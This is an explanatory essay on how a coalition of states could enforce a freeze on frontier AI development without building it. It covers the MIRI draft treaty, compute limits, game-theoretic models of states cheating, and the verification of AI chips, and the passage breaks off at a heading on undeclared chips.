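# Enforcing a freeze on frontier AI without building it

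## What is an enforced freeze in which the enforcers do not build?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of making more capable ones. Under an enforced freeze, a group of states would halt that work beyond a set level, at home and in all other countries, while people kept using existing AI. The enforcing states would follow the same limit. No such freeze exists as of December 2026, but there are proposals for one, including a complete treaty text. Since September 2026, AI companies and governments have argued publicly about whether development should at least slow down.

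Most people who want a freeze are worried about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They think developers may build it before anyone knows how to control it, and that a failure in one country could kill people in every country. For these reasons, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a halt. They add that a halt would also hold back mass unemployment, misuse and military instability, so a government could support it without sharing their view of superintelligence.

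A freeze stops models from improving past a ceiling, while a slowdown, which the AI companies call "pacing", only makes them improve more slowly.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model consists of numbers called weights, usually hundreds of billions or trillions of them. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from very large datasets, and then use post-training to adapt it to particular kinds of work. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

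Training consists of arithmetic, so engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, abbreviated FLOP. They usually compare hardware to the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and chips running at half their maximum speed, or roughly 10^15 operations per chip per second. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would then need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours.

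This is why most proposals try to control compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and a government can count chips, trace their sale and inspect buildings. The chips also depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China as an exception, since it is building its own supply chain.

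Building frontier AI also takes people and methods. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on adding up the contributors credited on several models and rounding upward for companies that don't publish such lists. The number who could lead a frontier project is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. Their methods matter as much as the hardware. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year, and the transformer design behind today's language models cut it about sevenfold by itself.

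A limit on compute is an indirect way to limit dangerous capabilities, and it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If states banned training above 10^24 FLOP and algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, then after three years a permitted run could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had by 2025 trained only about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. A ceiling on compute alone would therefore let capability reach and then pass the 2025 frontier, which is the main reason the draft also restricts research.

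### Who builds, who abstains and who gets policed

States could organise a halt in three ways, and they differ in who gives up what.

In one arrangement, a leading state continues to build frontier AI and uses export controls and other pressure to hold everyone else back. Scher and colleagues list this among the alternatives to their own plan. The enforcer gives up little, so its companies and voters have few grounds to resist, but the states it holds back have strong grounds because it asks them to renounce something it keeps. Nuclear nonproliferation works in much the same way, with five recognised nuclear powers policing a rule that does not bind them equally.

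Rivals can also restrain each other. Each accepts a limit because the other does, and each checks that the other complies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their missile treaties. Neither has to accept a lower status, but their deal does not restrain anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not police others, they estimate the pause would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. They base these figures on a public comparison of models by country in 2025. The figures are rough guesses about how long catching up would take, not about how long anyone would need to get from the frontier to superintelligence.

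Members of a non-building enforcement group both restrain each other and act together against outsiders. Outsiders can no longer complain that the enforcers keep the technology for themselves, and a third country can no longer overtake two rivals who have stopped without facing opposition. But the burden on members is heavier than under either alternative. They bear the cost of inspections and sanctions and the risk of confrontation, and they get no new frontier models in return. They must also police the world for years with AI no better than the ceiling allows, while an outsider who exceeded the ceiling would have better AI.

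Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running existing AI models. Researchers could build AI for particular uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars, as long as the work did not push general abilities towards superintelligence. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, although the governing council could cap yearly output to prevent stockpiling. Engineers could not design faster or more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that needs less electricity is easier to hide.

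Safety research would continue too, since the freeze is meant to gain time for it. The draft lets the treaty's technical staff exempt safety evaluations from the training limits. Some safety research would be hard to separate from forbidden work, because a better understanding of how a model learns can also help someone train a stronger one. The draft provides for resident American and Chinese auditors at organisations whose projects resemble restricted research.

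The permission to keep running existing models assumes that their use will not speed up the creation of superintelligence, which has become less plausible. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to have that effect. They also warned that once models could do a large part of AI research, a freeze would have to control inference as well as training, with more intrusive monitoring. A year later, in the exchange *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described researchers who increasingly find that their models help them build better ones faster. The enforcers of a freeze agreed now would have to monitor how people use the best current models, or withdraw some of them from use.

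### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and a list of precedents from arms control. It describes its numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block any new measure. Other states could join the agreement, and the Council might admit some of them as members. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Each of the two governments would also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with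 them. Scher and colleagues chose this design because they expect that neither government will take the other's word or an international body's.

The main limits are as follows.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
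| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including further training of models older than the agreement | Banned |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and location in a declared and monitored site |

The ban would immediately rule out training at scales developers have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The draft does not require their recall. Many circulate freely, and no inspector could retrieve every copy. The separate cap on post-training is meant to stop people from turning these older models into much stronger ones.

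The figure of sixteen chips follows from the arithmetic above. The largest cluster allowed outside the system could pass 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster in their territory and bring it into declared sites, and would then update their registers at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would continuously monitor the chips at declared sites, and operators would have to turn off any chip whose activity the inspectors could not identify. Scher and colleagues concede that small clusters are difficult to find, perhaps quite difficult below about a hundred chips.

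The research rules cover general training methods that would make models much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research anywhere. This is meant to stop companies from moving their laboratories to countries outside the agreement. The research rules are probably the most intrusive part of the draft for a democracy. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but are necessary here, because capability grows through both algorithms and hardware, and if the rules restricted only one, it could keep growing through the other.

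Members would begin with a presumption against exporting AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stay out. In a separate essay on non-parties, MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services and offering access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters to encourage them to join. If a state still moved towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and deny visas. As a last resort, the draft permits cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. It forbids annexation and regime change, and requires an attacker to state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Before leaving, a member must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face the same measures afterwards.

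The same measures formally apply to members. But the Executive Council must agree by consensus before it can order a short-notice inspection, and the draft doesn't take the vote away from a Council member under suspicion. If the United States suspected China, or the reverse, the formal procedure could stall immediately. Each country would then have to rely on its own intelligence service and its freedom to act on what that service finds, which the draft expressly preserves. For the two founders, the treaty therefore works more like mutual deterrence than policing.

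Scher and colleagues write in their introduction that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", gives up beneficial capabilities, risks leaks of sensitive information through inspections and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider racing worse. A reader who thinks superintelligence is much less dangerous than they do, or who trusts one country to handle it well, has little reason to accept them. The proposal is also untested. States have accepted inspections, production limits and restrictions on knowledge in other fields, and Scher and colleagues say this makes such measures feasible but does not prove they would work for AI.

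### Where governments and companies stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. It still does not, though people in power now discuss the subject.

In September 2026, shortly after a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity, several heads of rival AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, said that development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay proposing that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

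Amodei also ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty, but none of them is a freeze. His list starts with a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing of models before release, and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He argued that a speed limit would give up relatively little strategic advantage. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a separate statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development deliberately.

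China's foreign ministry rejected the idea, calling Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, reads this partly as opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy, and thinks the position could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Within two weeks the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was in Washington, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while President Donald Trump resisted curbs. China may therefore object to an American-led slowdown more than to limits as such, although calling for safeguards commits a government to very little.

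The US administration has not supported a slowdown. Leicht judged in September that Trump was not interested, and noted that companies would need the government's help even to coordinate among themselves, because competition law may stand in the way. Washington and Beijing have agreed only on modest measures, none of which limits training. The September summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents but, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at a further meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the outlet is a news aggregator and does not describe the guardrails. It adds that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the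 talks. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

On 6 December Amodei returned to the question and opposed a pause by the United States alone. He would support only a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he put the chances of China joining at "very low" but said "we should try". He thought a global pause might give safety researchers an extra year or two. He considered it more realistic that democracies would constrain China through export and security measures while adopting controls of their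 own, and that China would limit its AI because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. In that outcome, the leading states would slow down but keep building. The week before, Anthropic had announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

### What a freeze would have to get right

Amodei's condition is standard in arms control. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too, and that this confidence does not require trust. In a freeze whose enforcers do not build frontier AI either, that confidence would have to rest on five things.

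The incentive to defect, which means to break the freeze secretly or openly, must stay weak. If governments believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate the rest, each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. Most of that reason disappears if they believe superintelligence would destroy the winner too. Members must also be able to detect a secret project while they can still act against it, and to deny chips to any state that wants to build. They must threaten punishment that a defector expects them to carry out, even when the defector is large, armed and an important trading partner. The threat works only alongside assurance, the target's belief that it will be left in peace if it complies.

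All of this has to happen within the breakout time, the interval between a defector's first violation and a dangerous capability. The MIRI draft deliberately risks a shorter breakout time by keeping existing chips running under supervision, because they are so useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Under the draft, a government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit within hours, and nobody knows how much further it would have to go to reach a dangerous capability.

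## Why would a state break the freeze?

A government that has joined a freeze can keep to it or build in secret, and secret building is tempting whenever the government expects to come out ahead. Let p be the chance that other states find the project and stop it in time. Let G be what the government gains if the project succeeds, and L what it loses if the others stop it, both compared with keeping to the freeze. Cheating pays on average when

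(1 − p)G > pL

which is the same as p being smaller than G / (G + L). Inspectors have to push p above that figure. Governments rarely calculate like this, and nobody knows the true values, but the inspection condition makes it easier to see which beliefs matter and by how much.

If G is 100 and L is 50, to use invented numbers, p must exceed 0.67, so the other states would have to stop more than two in three secret projects. If the government sees a 5 percent chance that success ends in a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, its expected gain falls to 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45, and the required p falls to 0.47. If it also sees a 30 percent chance that a rival will build while it holds back, and expects to lose 100 if that happens, cheating avoids an expected loss of 30. The gain then rises to 75 and the required p to 0.60.

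To lower the required p from 0.67 to 0.47 by punishment alone, the other states would have to raise L from 50 to about 111, and the government would have to believe the threat. However large L is, punishment deters cheating only if inspectors catch some cheats. But a government that puts the chance of catastrophe above about 9 percent, and does not fear a rival, has nothing to gain from cheating even if nobody is watching. A government's view of AI risk can therefore matter more than the penalties it faces.

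In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that pause together. If one is caught cheating, the other starts building again. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating without a response and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The figure is low because Gan chose payoffs that make cooperation valuable. At that level of detection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and an enforcer that fears extinction would want far better odds.

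Gan's penalty works only if the other country would restart AI development in response to cheating. When Gan uses the risks of the underlying scenario, in which an open race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leading country would rather keep waiting than race. No amount of monitoring then deters cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Fear of AI lowers the gain from cheating, but it also makes the threat to restart less credible, so an enforcer that believes in the danger needs some other penalty.

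A freeze also becomes harder to sustain as compute grows. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. The lagging country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started when the pause began, but under six months if it started two years later. The monitoring needed to deter it becomes more expensive as that time shrinks, and after about 19 months of the pause it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If compute doubles every three months, this happens after about 11 months. The dates depend on assumed payoffs and costs, but the trend seems right, and it supports the cap on chip production that the MIRI draft allows.

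### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

These numbers can describe two different situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheat than that both do. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to build only if the other builds. The name comes from a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone.

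If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the government in the example gains 45 by cheating on a rival that complies. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors have to catch enough cheats to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance is 10 percent, the government would lose 10 by cheating, so it would keep to the freeze if it were sure that its rival would too. This is a stag hunt. But if the government sees a 30 percent chance that the rival will build, it can expect to gain 20 by building, and it breaks an agreement that it would have liked to keep. The inspectors' main job in this case is to show each government that the other is complying.

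Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact boundary between the two. Like several of the works below, their report for the research organisation RAND concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people at most or all mental work, rather than superintelligence. Two identical countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country at the normal pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when

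(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, when c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a rival that does not. If being first rather than second were worth 100 and x were 0.2, to invent numbers again, the boundary would lie at a cost of 30. Even above the boundary, both countries accelerating remains a stable outcome, because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

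Whether a state races or pauses depends partly on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) measures that harm in multiples of the value of winning safely, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the harm is below about 1.6 times that value, and that each pauses even if the other races if it is above about 8.9 times. Between those thresholds the rivals are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. When the rivals are unequal, the leader may also pause out of fear while the laggard keeps racing because it sees an opening. An enforcer that doesn't build frontier AI would face the same problem with an ambitious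 outsider.

A government would presumably lose more than nine times as much from human extinction as it could gain, so the result depends on whether it believes extinction is possible. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are shifting toward that belief, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in October 2023. But official concern can also fall, as it did when Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

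Both models fit a freeze poorly because they compare careful development of AGI with reckless development. In the RAND model, some country always develops AGI, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win. In a freeze, no country gets AGI, and a government that agreed to wait for it has more reason to leave the longer the wait lasts.

### A race that danger does not slow

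Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that even a very large catastrophe may not restrain anyone. Tan's model has two identical states, each trying to deploy AGI before the other. The first deployment ends the game. With probability π the system is safe and the state that deployed it receives its value V. Otherwise both states suffer a ruin D. Deployment costs I, and π rises with the time spent on safety research. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

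- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: −(1 − π)D

A state deploys when its payoff from deploying exceeds its payoff from not deploying. The loss from a catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out, leaving the condition πV > I. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the decision. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A state with no rival would deploy only if πV were larger than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to lose by it. Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000. Rivals would deploy once V passed 12.5, but they would expect to gain only if V passed 262.5. If D doubles, the upper threshold rises to 512.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so greater danger widens the region. Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race unless it led governments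 to change the payoffs.

The result depends on the payoff for coming second. Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys with the same chance of ruin, so the states never compare deployment with a world in which neither deploys. A working freeze makes that outcome possible, and the risk of ruin then affects the decision again. The same holds in the worked example. If the government is certain that its rival will build with the same 5 percent risk, it faces an expected catastrophe loss of 50 whether or not it cheats. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 95 and avoids an expected loss of 95 from the rival winning, so the required p rises to 0.79.

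Tan accepts part of this. The model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues let countries choose beforehand. Tan also expects that a state could go back to weighing costs and benefits normally if monitoring showed that its rival was far from deployment. But if monitoring showed that the rival was about to succeed, the state might rush out an unsafe system of its own. A freeze would therefore be more stable if its ceiling were well below dangerous capability rather than just short of it.

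Tan also varies the prize and the penalty. Sharing the benefits of safe AGI weakens the race, but with the numbers above, the second state would need about 49 percent of the value before the states would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both together. A financial penalty on unsafe deployment could have the same effect if it were twice the ruin each state suffers. Tan concedes that no one could post that much collateral against global ruin. It is also hard to see who would collect it from a great power. Adding more states does not remove the cancellation effect, but Tan leaves open what happens when some states would suffer more than others.

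### Whether the rival's choice is fixed

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the assumptions of people who favour racing and changes the payoffs step by step. Only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
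| Racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the others | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation lowers the risks and has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row a stag hunt. For the second row, they list dangers that remain even if developers learn to control their systems, such as misuse by the winner or a preventive war by the loser. They also argue that racing undermines safety research, because if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models. For the third row, they argue that domination probably requires a large lead, which rivals could shrink by stealing the leader's model weights or sabotaging its data centre.

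These payoffs are judgements, and someone who valued unopposed superintelligence at 6 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. But the argument does not require a low opinion of what AI can do. Katzke and Futerman had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing believe, the race becomes extremely dangerous, partly because it could lead to war between great powers.

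Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They therefore dispute a premise of Tan's argument rather than the algebra. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. In July 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models openly. That claim was easier to defend before September 2026, when the company heads called for a slowdown. Still, governments can stop competition between companies more easily than a race they have joined themselves.

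### The enforcers' own temptation

Members of a non-building coalition would feel the same pull as everyone else, and some of it would come from inside their own countries.

Companies have raised money, signed leases and ordered chips because they expect better models, and they would still have bills to pay during a freeze. Abraham and colleagues cite a forecast of $200 billion a year in private AI investment, and Roussel and colleagues mention a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to spend more than $53 billion working toward superintelligence. The hardware would keep some value during a freeze, because companies could still sell access to existing models, and they would save the cost of training the next ones. But investors who had paid for rapid progress would lose money, and they would lobby against the freeze. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has already used competition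 with China as an argument against regulation.

In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let countries choose again in every round and collect returns on ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when the normal pace brings better interim returns than acceleration does. It is harder to sustain under a freeze, because the enforcers would earn returns from ageing AI models, while a cheat could profit from better ones long before it came close to superintelligence.

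Defence ministries would have their own objections to a freeze. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, by helping an opponent locate its missile submarines or steer swarms of weapons against its command posts. Generals who expected a country outside the freeze to acquire such systems would ask for them too. An essay in Lawfare warns that second place in an AI race could mean annihilation in a war. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The MIRI draft allows AI with particular uses, and a defence ministry could describe much general research that way.

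Roussel and colleagues point out that the party in power in the United States has its own incentives, shaped by a four-year election cycle, which can conflict with the country's long-term interest. A freeze would have to last through several presidencies. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice to withdraw, so a new president could announce withdrawal on taking office and leave a year later. Voters might hold the government to the freeze, since Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But support is easy to express in a survey, and it might weaken once people connected the freeze with lost jobs or a fall in their pensions.

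Friendly governments can also suspect each other. The five powers that agreed to limit their navies in the Washington treaty of 1922 had fought on the same side in the First World War, but Italy built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed, and Japan later withdrew. Members of an AI coalition would similarly suspect an ally with many chips and skilled engineers, but could find it awkward to demand the inspections they would demand of a rival.

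Perhaps the most respectable reason to break the freeze is the belief that a responsible country should build frontier AI first. Tan finds this reasoning in how Amodei, Altman and Musk have each justified building it. In Tan's model, a state has an extra reason to deploy if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. That reason equals D multiplied by the difference in the chance of success, so it grows stronger the more the state fears catastrophe.

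This changes the earlier finding that fear of AI holds states back. In the worked example, the government put its own risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and its rival's chance of building at 30 percent. If it also thinks the rival's system would have a 15 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, its average loss from a rival's project grows by 150. This raises its gain from cheating from 75 to 120 and the required p from 0.60 to 0.71. For a government with the same rival and no worries about catastrophe, the required p would be 0.72. Fear of AI therefore does very little to restrain a government that thinks the danger lies mostly with other people, though it does restrain one that thinks the technology is dangerous in anyone's hands.

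### How enforcers could bind themselves

A government that expects this temptation can make cheating harder for itself in advance. It can start with a treaty, which defines what counts as a breach and gives other members grounds to respond. A treaty cannot stop a great power from leaving, however. The MIRI draft would require that power to hand over its large clusters, but only the other members could make it comply. Wagman suggests that governments agree early on a set of warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on the work that must slow or pause when they appear. Governments would then not have to negotiate the response during a crisis.

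Under a domestic ban, directors and engineers would risk prosecution, and an elected government would have to repeal the law in public or break it. But the executive might still authorise a classified project, and some countries have no court or regulator that could stop one. According to the essay *Local detours on a narrow path*, Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. The essay offers civil nuclear power as a more hopeful precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections in China alongside two Chinese bodies. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, however, China chooses which civilian plants it opens to the agency, so the precedent covers only those the government is willing to show.

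Allowing foreign inspectors on home soil is a stronger commitment, because they report directly to the rival. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked the output of a plant in Utah. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes an AI equivalent, in which inspectors work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres and can question them. A government could expel the inspectors, but doing so would itself alert the rival. A government with no intention of cheating might also refuse inspectors because they could learn military secrets, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out.

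Dismantling chips and factories would bind a government most tightly, because no election or cabinet meeting could quickly undo it. If states instead keep their chips under supervision, any of them could suddenly break away. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats this as a source of instability, but concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable overall, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. Dismantling would remove most of the danger of a sudden break, but the enforcers would also lose much of the AI they already use and could no longer threaten to restart if someone else cheated. They would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force.

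### Promises under pressure

Some people think the freeze would not survive a serious crisis. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, from August 2026, quotes several versions of the argument that if we do not build it, they will. In one, Hunter Ash argues that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, because the loser cannot build its own system in retaliation once the winner has attacked. Ash also expects any treaty to be "near-impossible to enforce". The sceptics have some historical support, since the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 during a moratorium.

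The usual answer is reciprocity. Abraham and colleagues examine a strategy in which both countries hold back in every round, but if either one accelerates, both accelerate from then on. The prospect of losing all future cooperation can outweigh a single gain from cheating. If both countries know which round is the last, cooperation fails. Neither can punish cheating in the last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. AI creates a similar difficulty because the game ends when one country succeeds, and the other cannot punish a winner that already dominates it. Reciprocity can therefore support a freeze while breakout takes a long time, making success in any single round unlikely. If a government could get from its first violation to a dangerous system in a few weeks, Ash's objection would be hard to answer.

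States might also keep to a freeze out of shared fear. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a freeze to a wartime alliance between enemies. Athens fought beside Sparta against Persia, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. On this view, the United States and China could cooperate without being friends if both believed that superintelligence threatened them at least as seriously as those common enemies threatened the earlier allies.

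In the same cases, cooperation depended heavily on the threat being immediate. The Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler until he attacked it. Venice, another of MIRI's examples, left the Holy League against the Ottomans in 1573 and made a separate peace. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and that superintelligence is not an external enemy like a hostile state. A successful freeze could weaken itself by preventing many of the frightening incidents that might otherwise keep governments committed.

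MIRI also expects that some powerful actors will want superintelligence so much, whatever the risk, that no penalty can deter them. The inspection condition no longer helps with such actors, so the coalition would have to find and stop every serious attempt.

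## Could a secret AI project be found in time?

A coalition can stop a secret AI project only if it finds the project early enough to act. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work.) It starts from the principle that inspectors must monitor chips wherever someone has enough of them to break the agreement. Inspectors must therefore keep monitored chips from forbidden use, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the permitted amount of compute falls, the search for undeclared chips is the first of these tasks to fail. The existing proposals also give that search less attention than the monitoring of declared sites.

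### Chips the inspectors know about

Inspectors who can walk into a data centre have many ways to check what its chips are doing. The scheme Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient builds on the MIRI draft's monitored sites. Tamper-proof cameras watch the machines, and separate instruments measure their power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun a declared job and compare the results. As a last resort, they can cut power to the whole building.

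Koopmanschap and Barten expect this scheme to work even under a low compute threshold, because a shutdown always remains possible. But they assess only technical feasibility and leave out law, commerce and sovereignty, although the scheme would require a government to let foreigners turn off its data centres.

A freeze that lets people keep using existing AI needs gentler methods, since most chips would go on running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks that could eventually verify such a freeze, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, given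 serious effort. One obstacle is that rivals would not trust monitoring processors made by each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor the data going into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust.

New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its place in a monitored building, and governments would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such a factory is too large and complex. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. It considers only methods that could be working within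 about a year.

If tracking succeeded, the hidden stock of chips would stop growing, and the inspectors' hardest search would come at the start of the agreement, when they had to account for the chips that companies had already sold.

### Chips that nobody has declared

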